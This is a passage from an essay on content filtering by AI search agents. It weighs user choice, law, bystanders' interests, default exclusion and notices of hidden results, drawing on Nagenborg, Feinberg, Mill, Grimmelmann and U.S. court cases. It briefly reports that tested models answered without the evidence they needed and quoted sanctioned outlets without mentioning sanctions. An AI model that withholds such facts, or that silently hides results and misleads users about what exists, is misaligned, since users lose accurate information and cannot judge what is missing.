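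Users may find it hard to put what they object to into words, as people do when they try to define pornography. They may know at once that a picture is not what they meant to allow, but be unable to say which word in their instructions let it through. A carelessly worded rule can also hide too much without the user noticing. For example, "No war pictures" could hide a museum's collection for months before the user wonders why they have never seen it. An agent could show a sample of what a new rule would hide before it takes effect.

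If an agent learns what to exclude from users' behaviour, users don't have to write the rules themselves, but the rules are harder to inspect. Someone who skips every article about a war for a fortnight may be tired of the subject or on holiday. If the agent concludes that they always want those articles left out, it will leave them under-informed for reasons that neither the agent nor the user has stated. An agent should therefore treat a learned exclusion as a suggestion and ask the user to confirm it.

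Nagenborg's "bad users" can do more harm if the agent they train also serves other people. Someone who trains their own agent to bring them only propaganda mainly harms their own view of the world. But if an agent pools what it learns from many users, a few hundred determined people could train it to treat a minority's news sites as obscene. It is safer to apply the norms learned from a user only to that user's account.

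Nagenborg also asks what an agent should do when the law forbids a task that its user considers legitimate, or even morally necessary. He gives no answer, but much depends on whether the user wants more or less than the law permits. The agent can leave out lawful material at the user's request without anyone else's consent, but neither of them has the authority to grant an exception to the law. The picture researcher may believe, perhaps rightly, that a banned poster belongs in a history of propaganda, but even if the agent has learned this preference, supplying the poster is still unlawful.

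Leaving everything to the user also ignores other people with a stake in the search, such as someone filmed without consent.

### Whose norms travel

Nagenborg wrote for a journal issue about Africa, and his main concern was how such agents might affect countries that do not build them. Critics had already asked what values Western designers unconsciously put into communication software, but designers of an artificial moral agent put values in on purpose. He called this worry digital imperialism.

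He suggested that filtering in line with German law might suit many African users, and that some might even want it. As an example of imported norms fitting poorly, he described an agent designed to protect privacy. In a more community-minded culture that values privacy differently, such an agent might withhold information that its users would expect to share.

He also thought that agents could widen the gap between rich and poor countries even without a moral filter. People in rich countries are more likely to use agents, so publishers may come to organise the web more for agents and less for human readers, which would make it harder to use without an agent. But an agent that people can talk to over a mobile phone might help those who can't read.

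Some evidence suggests that today's models lean towards the values of rich countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared answers from five OpenAI models with international survey data on people's values. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling a model to answer as a person from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's average in most cases.

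This suggests that a search provider could set different defaults in different places, as Nagenborg's learning agent would do by itself. But a default based on a country's average may not suit everyone who lives there. Local people also don't always choose the local norms. In Germany, an agent that adapted by dropping the sites on a secret list would be following the decisions of a panel of twelve, and in China it would be following the country's censors. A woman in a conservative country who wants advice on contraception may be better served by the foreign default, and she is unlikely to see it as imperialism.

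Nagenborg hoped that asking what makes an agent moral would start a conversation between cultures to which African philosophy could contribute, instead of treating Africa only as a victim of Western technology. So far, companies in California have written the main documents in this area, and at most a few of the people most affected by them have had any input, through a survey.

### Letting the parties argue

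*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a kind of moral council inside the machine, named after Pinocchio's conscience, instead of a single authority. Each party with a stake, such as the state, the manufacturer or the user, supplies its norms in advance. Software turns those norms into arguments about the case at hand and works out which arguments can be accepted together.

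Their own example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana and must decide whether to tell the parents, the police or nobody. The method also suits a page of sex education. Suppose that a 15-year-old asks a school's search agent how contraception works. The agent finds a clear page with anatomical diagrams, and the filter flags it as pornography. The state, the school and the student have between them supplied norms that yield four arguments:

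| Argument | Source | Conclusion | Reason | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | State | Withhold | The filter flagged the page, so it is pornography, which the law keeps from minors | Legality, child protection |
| Diagram | State | None by itself | The law does not count teaching diagrams as pornography | None |
| Approval | School | Withhold | The law lets schools approve material, parents rely on this, and nobody has approved the page | Legality, parental trust |
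| Health | Student | Show | The student asked a health question and the page answers it | Health |

Arguments can attack one another in three ways. Two arguments rebut each other when they reach opposite conclusions, as Health does with both Approval and Ban. Diagram undercuts Ban. According to Diagram, the filter did flag the page and the law does ban pornography for minors, but the flag doesn't make this page pornography. An argument can also undermine another by disproving one of its assumptions. If the school nurse had approved the page last term, a record of that would undermine Approval.

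The software then looks for sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that can answer every attack from outside. Nothing attacks Diagram, so it stands and Ban falls. The state's objection has disappeared on the state's own terms, which is a real achievement, since a simple ranking with the state at the top would have withheld the page. Approval and Health remain, and each attacks the other. The largest acceptable sets are therefore

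{Diagram, Approval} and {Diagram, Health}

and the council is split between withholding the page and showing it.

Liao and colleagues break such ties by comparing the values that support each set. We can assume that legality matters most, then health, then parental trust. Legality and parental trust support the school's set, while only health supports the student's. There are two standard ways to compare these groups of values.

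Under the "democratic" principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that matters at least as much. The school's legality outranks the student's health, and none of the student's values matters as much as legality, so the agent withholds the page.

Under the "elitist" principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if the second contains a value that every value in the first equals or outranks. Health outranks parental trust, so the student's set passes this test and the school's fails, and the agent therefore shows the page.

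The page, the norms and the order of values are the same in both cases. Whether the student sees the page depends on a technical choice about how to compare sets, which a programmer might make without consulting anybody.

A later version of the system, described in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023), needs such a tie-break less often because it can combine norms from different parties into arguments that none of them put forward alone. The state's curriculum might count contraception as a school subject, and the school might have a rule that pupils can open pages on curriculum subjects without approval. Together these form the argument that this page needs no approval, which undercuts the school's objection. Only Health is left, and the agent shows the page. The state and the school would each have to accept the part of the argument that it wrote.

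If combining norms doesn't help, the system applies its own rules for which party should prevail in which situation. Someone has to write those rules, but Liao and colleagues take them as given. In the 2018 version, they expected certification authorities to supply the order of values, though a user might set it for a system that can do little damage. What counts as objectionable then depends on the order of values instead of a list of banned pages, and fewer people will notice who decides it.

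The approach also requires the parties to foresee the situations that matter and write formal norms for them, which is plausible for a smoke detector but much less so for the whole web. Even then, two outcomes can be equally justified. The method also doesn't check whether the norms are good, so a state that bans all mention of contraception would supply an argument that no party could defeat using its norms.

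Its best feature is the explanation it can give. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that argumentation may make an agent's decisions easier to explain because it conveys a sense of cause. In the school example, the agent could tell the student that the page exists, that the law allows it and that the school has not approved it, so the student would know whom to ask. German users in 2002 had less information about what Google had left out.

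Liao and colleagues argue that giving any one party sole control would produce rules that favour that party. Sharing control doesn't guarantee fairness either. Their 2018 paper warns that if the state and the manufacturer enter their norms first, a user who has seen those norms could write others to get round them. In a school, the student seems more likely to be at a disadvantage, because the provider and the school would have entered their norms before the student first opened the agent, and might give the student no way to add any.

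## When the filter and the request conflict

Nagenborg's exception seems to make an agent's list of excluded classes harmless, however the agent gets that list. Users don't see pornography or propaganda unless they ask for it. The norm becomes a default, so on this argument filtering no longer conflicts with user choice.

### Offence, harm and mistakes

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may use power over someone against their will only "to prevent harm to others". An adult who looks at lawful pornography in private doesn't obviously harm anyone else, so by Mill's principle nobody should stop them. But the principle gives no clear reason to keep other people from coming across it, because an unpleasant surprise is hardly an injury.

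The offence principle supplies that reason. Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, considers a sexually explicit billboard in Times Square. It probably injures nobody, yet even a committed liberal would struggle to defend it, so Feinberg reluctantly accepts that offence can sometimes justify a ban. He would allow one only if almost anyone picked at random from the country would be likely to find the thing offensive, and if people could not avoid it without unreasonable effort.

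An obscene book on a shop shelf fails the second test. Its readers want it, people who don't open it don't see its contents, and someone who opens it by mistake can close it. Feinberg sees no reason to suppress such books except perhaps to protect children, and he thinks limits on sales could protect them.

An explicit picture in the results for "cheerleaders" is like one on a billboard, because people see it without choosing to. If the user searched for "cheerleader porn", the same picture is like one in a book they chose to open. Excluding such pictures by default lets users choose whether to see them.

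Feinberg (1985), in *Offense to others*, held that preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a relevant reason for a legal ban. A filter that any adult can switch off needs less justification than a ban, but his first test is still a useful guide to how wide the excluded class should be. Many people see nothing offensive in a painted nude or a breastfeeding mother. Hiding too much may also backfire. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, replies to Feinberg that regulating offence can make people quicker to take it. He was writing about law, but if the same is true of filters, an agent that hid every painted nude could make the next one people see more shocking.

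The risk that readers may not recognise propaganda as propaganda is a much better reason for leaving it out than the offence it causes. A war poster that appals one side pleases the other, and the people propaganda persuades are rarely the ones it shocks.

Mill's example of this kind of mistake is a person stepping onto an unsafe bridge. An official who has no time to warn the person may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If there is time, the official should give the warning and let the person decide. Feinberg develops this into a standard of voluntariness, under which the state may protect people from their own choices only when those choices are substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether they are.

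He illustrates it with a patient, Mr Roe, who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If Roe wrongly believes the drug is harmless, a refusal protects him from his ignorance. If he knows the risk and thinks the pleasure is worth it, the state should not overrule him, unless the danger is so extreme that one must doubt his state of mind.

A reader who wants independent war reporting but receives an article copied from RT is like the mistaken Roe, while a historian who asks for RT by name is like the informed one. Mill would pull the walker back when there is no time to warn him, but a search agent nearly always has time to give a warning, so his reasoning supports labelling propaganda more than hiding it.

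Sometimes the same user sets the filter and later asks for what it blocks. Someone trying to give up pornography, for example, might tell an agent to exclude it whatever they say later, and then ask for it late at night. Feinberg lists compulsion and alcohol among the things that make a choice less voluntary. A one-day delay that the user agreed to in advance seems a fair response, because it gives them a chance to reconsider without binding them permanently.

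### Asking for what you don't know is missing

American public libraries have already tested a filter with an exception for requests. *United States v. American Library Association, Inc* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington) explains that the Children's Internet Protection Act denied libraries federal money for internet access unless they installed filters against obscenity and pornography. The librarians' association sued and lost. *Cyberspace, Censorship, and the Constitution* (Nelson, 2004) reports a six-to-three vote and objects that the filters let some pornography through while blocking a great deal of legitimate information for children and adults.

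In deciding *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), four U.S. Supreme Court justices relied on the government's assurance that a librarian could disable the filter whenever a patron asked. Justice John Paul Stevens answered in dissent that "a patron is unlikely to know what is being hidden" (quoted in Sween, 2009) and so can't tell whether there is any point in asking.

A search agent makes this problem worse. A library filter usually displays a message when someone tries to open a blocked page, but an agent that drops a page from its results gives the user nothing to click on.

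In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann (2014) argues that an imbalance of information is part of searching. Users usually know what they want, but the search engine has far more information about what exists, so they can't check whether it has left something out. Some users don't yet know what they want. Grimmelmann gives the example of a teenager working out whether he is gay. If his searches never turn up gay writers, he can't ask for a perspective he hasn't met.

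A filter can leave out mostly one side of a subject. In a court case that Grimmelmann cites, a Missouri school district used a filter that classed sites hostile to gay people as "religion" and let them through, but classed supportive sites as "sexuality" and blocked them. A pupil there would have found plenty of pages on the subject and had no reason to think any were missing. In 2012, a federal court ordered the district to stop using the filter.

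A notice helps only if it lets the user judge whether the hidden results are worth asking for. "Some results are hidden" could refer to spam. The picture researcher would learn much more from "Twelve nude photographs are hidden, nine of them on museum sites".

### When asking is costly or revealing

A 1962 U.S. law told the Post Office to hold back unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda" and destroy it unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it required addressees to perform an official act, returning the card, to exercise a constitutional right. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, this was the first decision to hold that the First Amendment includes a right to receive information.

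Until March 1965, shortly before the ruling, the card had a space for requesting similar publications, and the Post Office kept a list of the people who filled it in. The government then stopped keeping the list, but addressees had to return a card for every item. The only standing instruction they could give was to refuse all such mail. The Post Office assumed that anyone who didn't reply didn't want the mail. The U.S. Supreme Court (1965) expected the requirement to deter people, especially those in sensitive jobs.

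The Post Office had made requests for propaganda less revealing by making them more work. An agent can keep requests both private and easy by storing a standing permission on the user's own device, where the provider can't compile a list of everyone who wants propaganda.

The First Amendment restrains governments, so an American company may lawfully adopt the rule that the Post Office could not. The library decision also shows that the Court accepts some filters that people must ask to have lifted. One difference is that the Post Office was holding mail already addressed to a particular person, whereas a library chooses what to offer everyone. A provider that decides what to index is more like the library, but an agent that finds a page for one user and then keeps it from them is more like the Post Office.

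### People the request can't speak for

Mill's principle protects a user's choice only as far as it affects nobody else. A user who searches for intimate images that someone's former partner posted without consent can't waive the interests of the person shown, however clearly the user asks. Grimmelmann calls these victims bystanders, for whom "search works best when it works least", even when the website, the user and the search engine are all satisfied.

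An agent can't tell from a photograph whether the people shown consented, so it has to rely on reports from them and on lists that providers compile from those reports. A credible report should outweigh any request from an ordinary user.

The picture researcher's project raises a milder version of the problem. Studios secretly sold photographs of models who may have agreed to pose but not to the sale. None of the models from the 1890s is alive, but some from the 1960s may be. A museum's decision to exhibit a photograph suggests that somebody has considered the question of consent, though it doesn't prove that the model agreed.

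Some feminist philosophers argue that pornography affects many more bystanders than this. Mendus (1998), in *What justifies legislating against pornography?*, sets out the view that it damages the self-esteem of women as a group, much as racist speech damages that of minorities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex Markets* reports Anne Eaton's argument that pornography presents women's subordination as sexually pleasurable, and that this makes it unusually effective at shaping what its viewers want.

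If Eaton is right, private viewing can harm other people, and Mill's defence of the request fails for pornography of that kind. But default exclusion would also be a poor remedy, because it still supplies the material to people who ask for it, who are presumably the viewers she is worried about. A filter that looks for nudity also can't distinguish pictures that eroticise subordination from those that don't. Propaganda raises a similar problem, because a reader who asks for it and believes it may act on it by voting or fighting. Having asked for it doesn't make the reader less likely to do so, though a label might.

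### People who need the material for work

A historian of propaganda or a doctor looking for photographs of a genital skin disease can ask for excluded content like any other user, but they have to ask constantly, and a model or a separate classifier may still refuse. An operator can solve much of this problem. For example, a hospital knows who its doctors are, so it can lift the exclusion on medical images for all of them, and they don't have to explain each search.

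Content moderators are a harder case. A moderator may have to look at a reported intimate image to remove it, which serves the interests of the person shown. An agent can't accept "I am a moderator" from a stranger as proof, so permission to view such images should also come from an operator, within a system that records who opened what. That permission shouldn't extend to searching the open web for more of them.

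Moderators may also ask for pictures they aren't glad to see. The earlier calculation of when to hide a page treats S, the harm of showing it, as zero once the user has asked for it. But S may remain high for someone who reviews violent or sexual pictures all day. Even when they ask for such pictures directly, it is sensible for the agent to blur each one until they choose to reveal it, or to describe it in words first.

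### Conduit, editor or advisor

Whether a user has been wronged by a silent filter depends partly on what a search engine is for. Grimmelmann distinguishes three views.

On the conduit view, a search engine exists to connect users with websites, as a telephone company connects callers. People who hold this view compare search results to maps, which can be accurate or distorted, and worry about the sites the engine leaves out. On the editor view, a search engine resembles a newspaper because it selects and arranges other people's material, and its ranking is an opinion.

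American courts have tended to favor the editor view. After Google cut the importance score of a company called Search King from 8 to 4, a federal court held that the score was a constitutionally protected opinion. In 2014 another court dismissed a suit by democracy activists whose writing Baidu had left out of its results. Google has argued both ways. In 2006 its lawyer called its standards for websites "entirely subjective", but in 2012 a spokesman attributed its embarrassing search suggestions about a German politician's wife to "objective factors".

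Grimmelmann prefers to see a search engine as the user's advisor. The user describes a goal, the engine recommends pages, and the user decides. On this view, the law should give users access to good advisors and make those advisors loyal. A loyal search engine doesn't return results it knows are irrelevant, misuse sensitive queries, conceal important facts about how it produces results, or let its conflicts of interest shape what it returns. Users can waive these duties, but only if they know what they are agreeing to.

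He didn't apply the three views to default exclusion, but their implications are fairly clear:

| View | A silent filter | A refused request for lawful material |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit | Wrongs the website, even if users are content | Wrong, like refusing to connect a call |
| Editor | Acceptable, since newspapers don't list the stories they reject | Acceptable, and the user can go elsewhere |
| Advisor | Acceptable only if users know the filter exists and can find out what it does | Needs a reason that the user can hear |

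The conduit view would condemn every ranking, because every ranking puts some sites where few people will look. Under the editor view, users can leave, but a user who can't see the filter has no reason to. The advisor view avoids both problems and allows for honest disagreement. Grimmelmann (2014), in *Speech Engines Goes Gold*, says that dishonesty is a basis for regulation but disagreement about the right results is not. A provider that sincerely classes a museum's nude as pornography has made a debatable judgement, but if its agent then tells the picture researcher that the museum has no nudes, the agent has misled them.

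Tushnet (2013), in *Discussant*, records two objections from a conference on the theory. One is that the advisor view may not differ much from a sensible conduit view, which would also accept a range of rankings. The other is that if trust is enough to create a duty of loyalty, such duties are hard to limit, and a restaurant review site might have them too. The first objection has some force for ordinary ranking but less for default exclusion, because a conduit owes its duty to the website, while an advisor owes it to the user, who may want the website left out.

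The second objection matters less for an agent that acts for one user. Grimmelmann thinks search engines are probably not agents in the legal sense, because they don't usually deal with others on the user's behalf and the user doesn't control how they index and rank pages. A language-model search agent does deal with others when it queries search engines and opens websites for the user, who can tell it to stop or change direction. The user still doesn't control the index, and the provider and operator also give the agent instructions, so its loyalty is divided. But a person who delegates a task to such an agent has more reason to expect loyalty than someone glancing at restaurant reviews.

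The agent is also something of an editor because it writes the answer. Grimmelmann worries that advice becomes a command when search engines tell people what to do instead of helping them choose. Users can notice when ten links all take the same side, but they have little to compare a single answer with, so an agent has a stronger duty than a search engine to mention what it left out.

### Whether a default preserves choice

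The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that defaults can guide people without taking away their freedom. Somebody has to decide what happens when a user does nothing, so the default may as well suit most people, provided that the others can easily change it.

The usual reply is that few people change defaults. Far more employees join workplace pensions, for instance, when employers enrol them automatically than when they have to sign up. If the same is true of search filters, whoever sets the default decides what most people see, and the right to change it matters mainly to a determined minority.

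Little public data exists on how people use search filters. In 2012, Google said its new image-search default resembled what most users already had, which suggests that most people had kept the old default. They may have liked it or never noticed the setting.

A provider could estimate how many adults want the filter by turning it on by default for one random group and off for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the first group leave it on and 20 per cent of the second group turn it on. Assuming that nobody picks a setting just to defy the default, 20 per cent of people want the filter enough to turn it on, 10 per cent dislike it enough to turn it off, and the other 70 per cent keep whichever setting they are given. A provider that tested only the first group could wrongly claim that 90 per cent of users had chosen the filter.

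The Post Office made a similar mistake when it treated an unreturned card as a refusal. Some addressees presumably didn't want the mail, but others may have lost the card or been afraid to return it.

The important part of Thaler and Sunstein's argument is therefore their condition that a default preserves choice only if people know about it and can opt out easily and privately. A visible button for showing hidden results meets that condition for most adults, but a setting that is three menus deep or that an employer can see does not.

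### Telling users what is missing

When Google removes a result after a legal complaint, it may put a notice on the results page, sometimes with a link to Lumen, a public database of takedown requests. From the notice, users learn that the results for that search are incomplete, and researchers can check the database to see who asked for the removal and why. Google also publishes summaries of removal requests from governments and courts. These show patterns in the requests, but users can't use them to find out whether today's results are affected.

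Mojeek's policy requires a government that wants a page removed to identify the page, the reason, the law and the institution making the request. Mojeek will not respond to an incomplete request, and people can appeal a mistaken legal removal. According to the policy, no government has yet asked it to remove anything, and Mojeek promises a report after the end of each year. Mojeek warns that a missing page has rarely been removed and was more likely missed for a technical reason, so an agent shouldn't present every gap as censorship.

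Most of these notices are for people reading a results page, and an agent may never receive them. Websites can signal the problem to software more clearly with the standard response code 451, which means that a page is unavailable for legal reasons. An agent that receives this code can tell the user why the page is missing. Search tools could similarly return, with each set of results, the number of pages withheld, their class, the reason, and whether the user can lift the exclusion.

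The agent then has to pass the information on, and models have a poor record of doing so thus far. In the tests described earlier, strong models mostly answered even with the relevant passages deleted, and chatbots often quoted sanctioned outlets without mentioning the sanctions. A model that omits such facts when it can see them may also omit a notice.

A notice can also reveal too much. If someone searches for a colleague's name and the agent replies that it has withheld intimate images, it has disclosed that the images exist. Google has dealt with a related problem in Europe by showing a notice on searches for people's names, saying it may have removed some results under data protection law, whether or not it has. An agent could likewise tell everyone who searches for a person that it never returns intimate images shared without consent.

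### Choosing a response

An agent can do more than show or hide a page. The table covers the case where the picture researcher is an adult who has asked for propaganda posters and nude photography.

| Response | When it is justified | In the picture researcher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Show | The user has asked, the material is lawful, and no one else has a strong claim against it | Wartime posters, and nudes that museums display |
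| Blur, with a way to reveal | The request may not cover the picture, or the user may need it without wanting to see it at once | Studio photographs that might count as pornography |
| Label | The user could mistake who made the material or why | The government and date behind each poster |
| Describe without reproducing | The user needs to know about the material, but the agent may not show it | A poster that the researcher's country forbids anyone to display |
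| Ask | Only the user knows the answer, and a wrong guess would waste much of the work | Whether the history should cover erotic photographs |
| Decline with a reason | A law or another person's interests outweigh the request | A photograph that its model has reported as published without consent |

The agent should first check for legal bans and for people like that model, because the wording of the request can't change the answer in those cases. It can then show the posters with their labels, since the researcher asked for propaganda by name. Labels are useful even to an expert, who may not know which ministry printed a particular poster.

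It is still unclear whether to include the erotic studio photographs. If they are a small part of the history, the agent can blur them and continue. If half of the history depends on them, it should ask early: "Many photographs of this period were sold as erotica. Should the history include them?"

The agent can usually describe the forbidden poster's design, say which law keeps it out and name an archive that holds a copy. But a description of the reported photograph could identify the model and help someone find the picture elsewhere, so the agent should say only that it has left out material to protect the privacy of the people shown.
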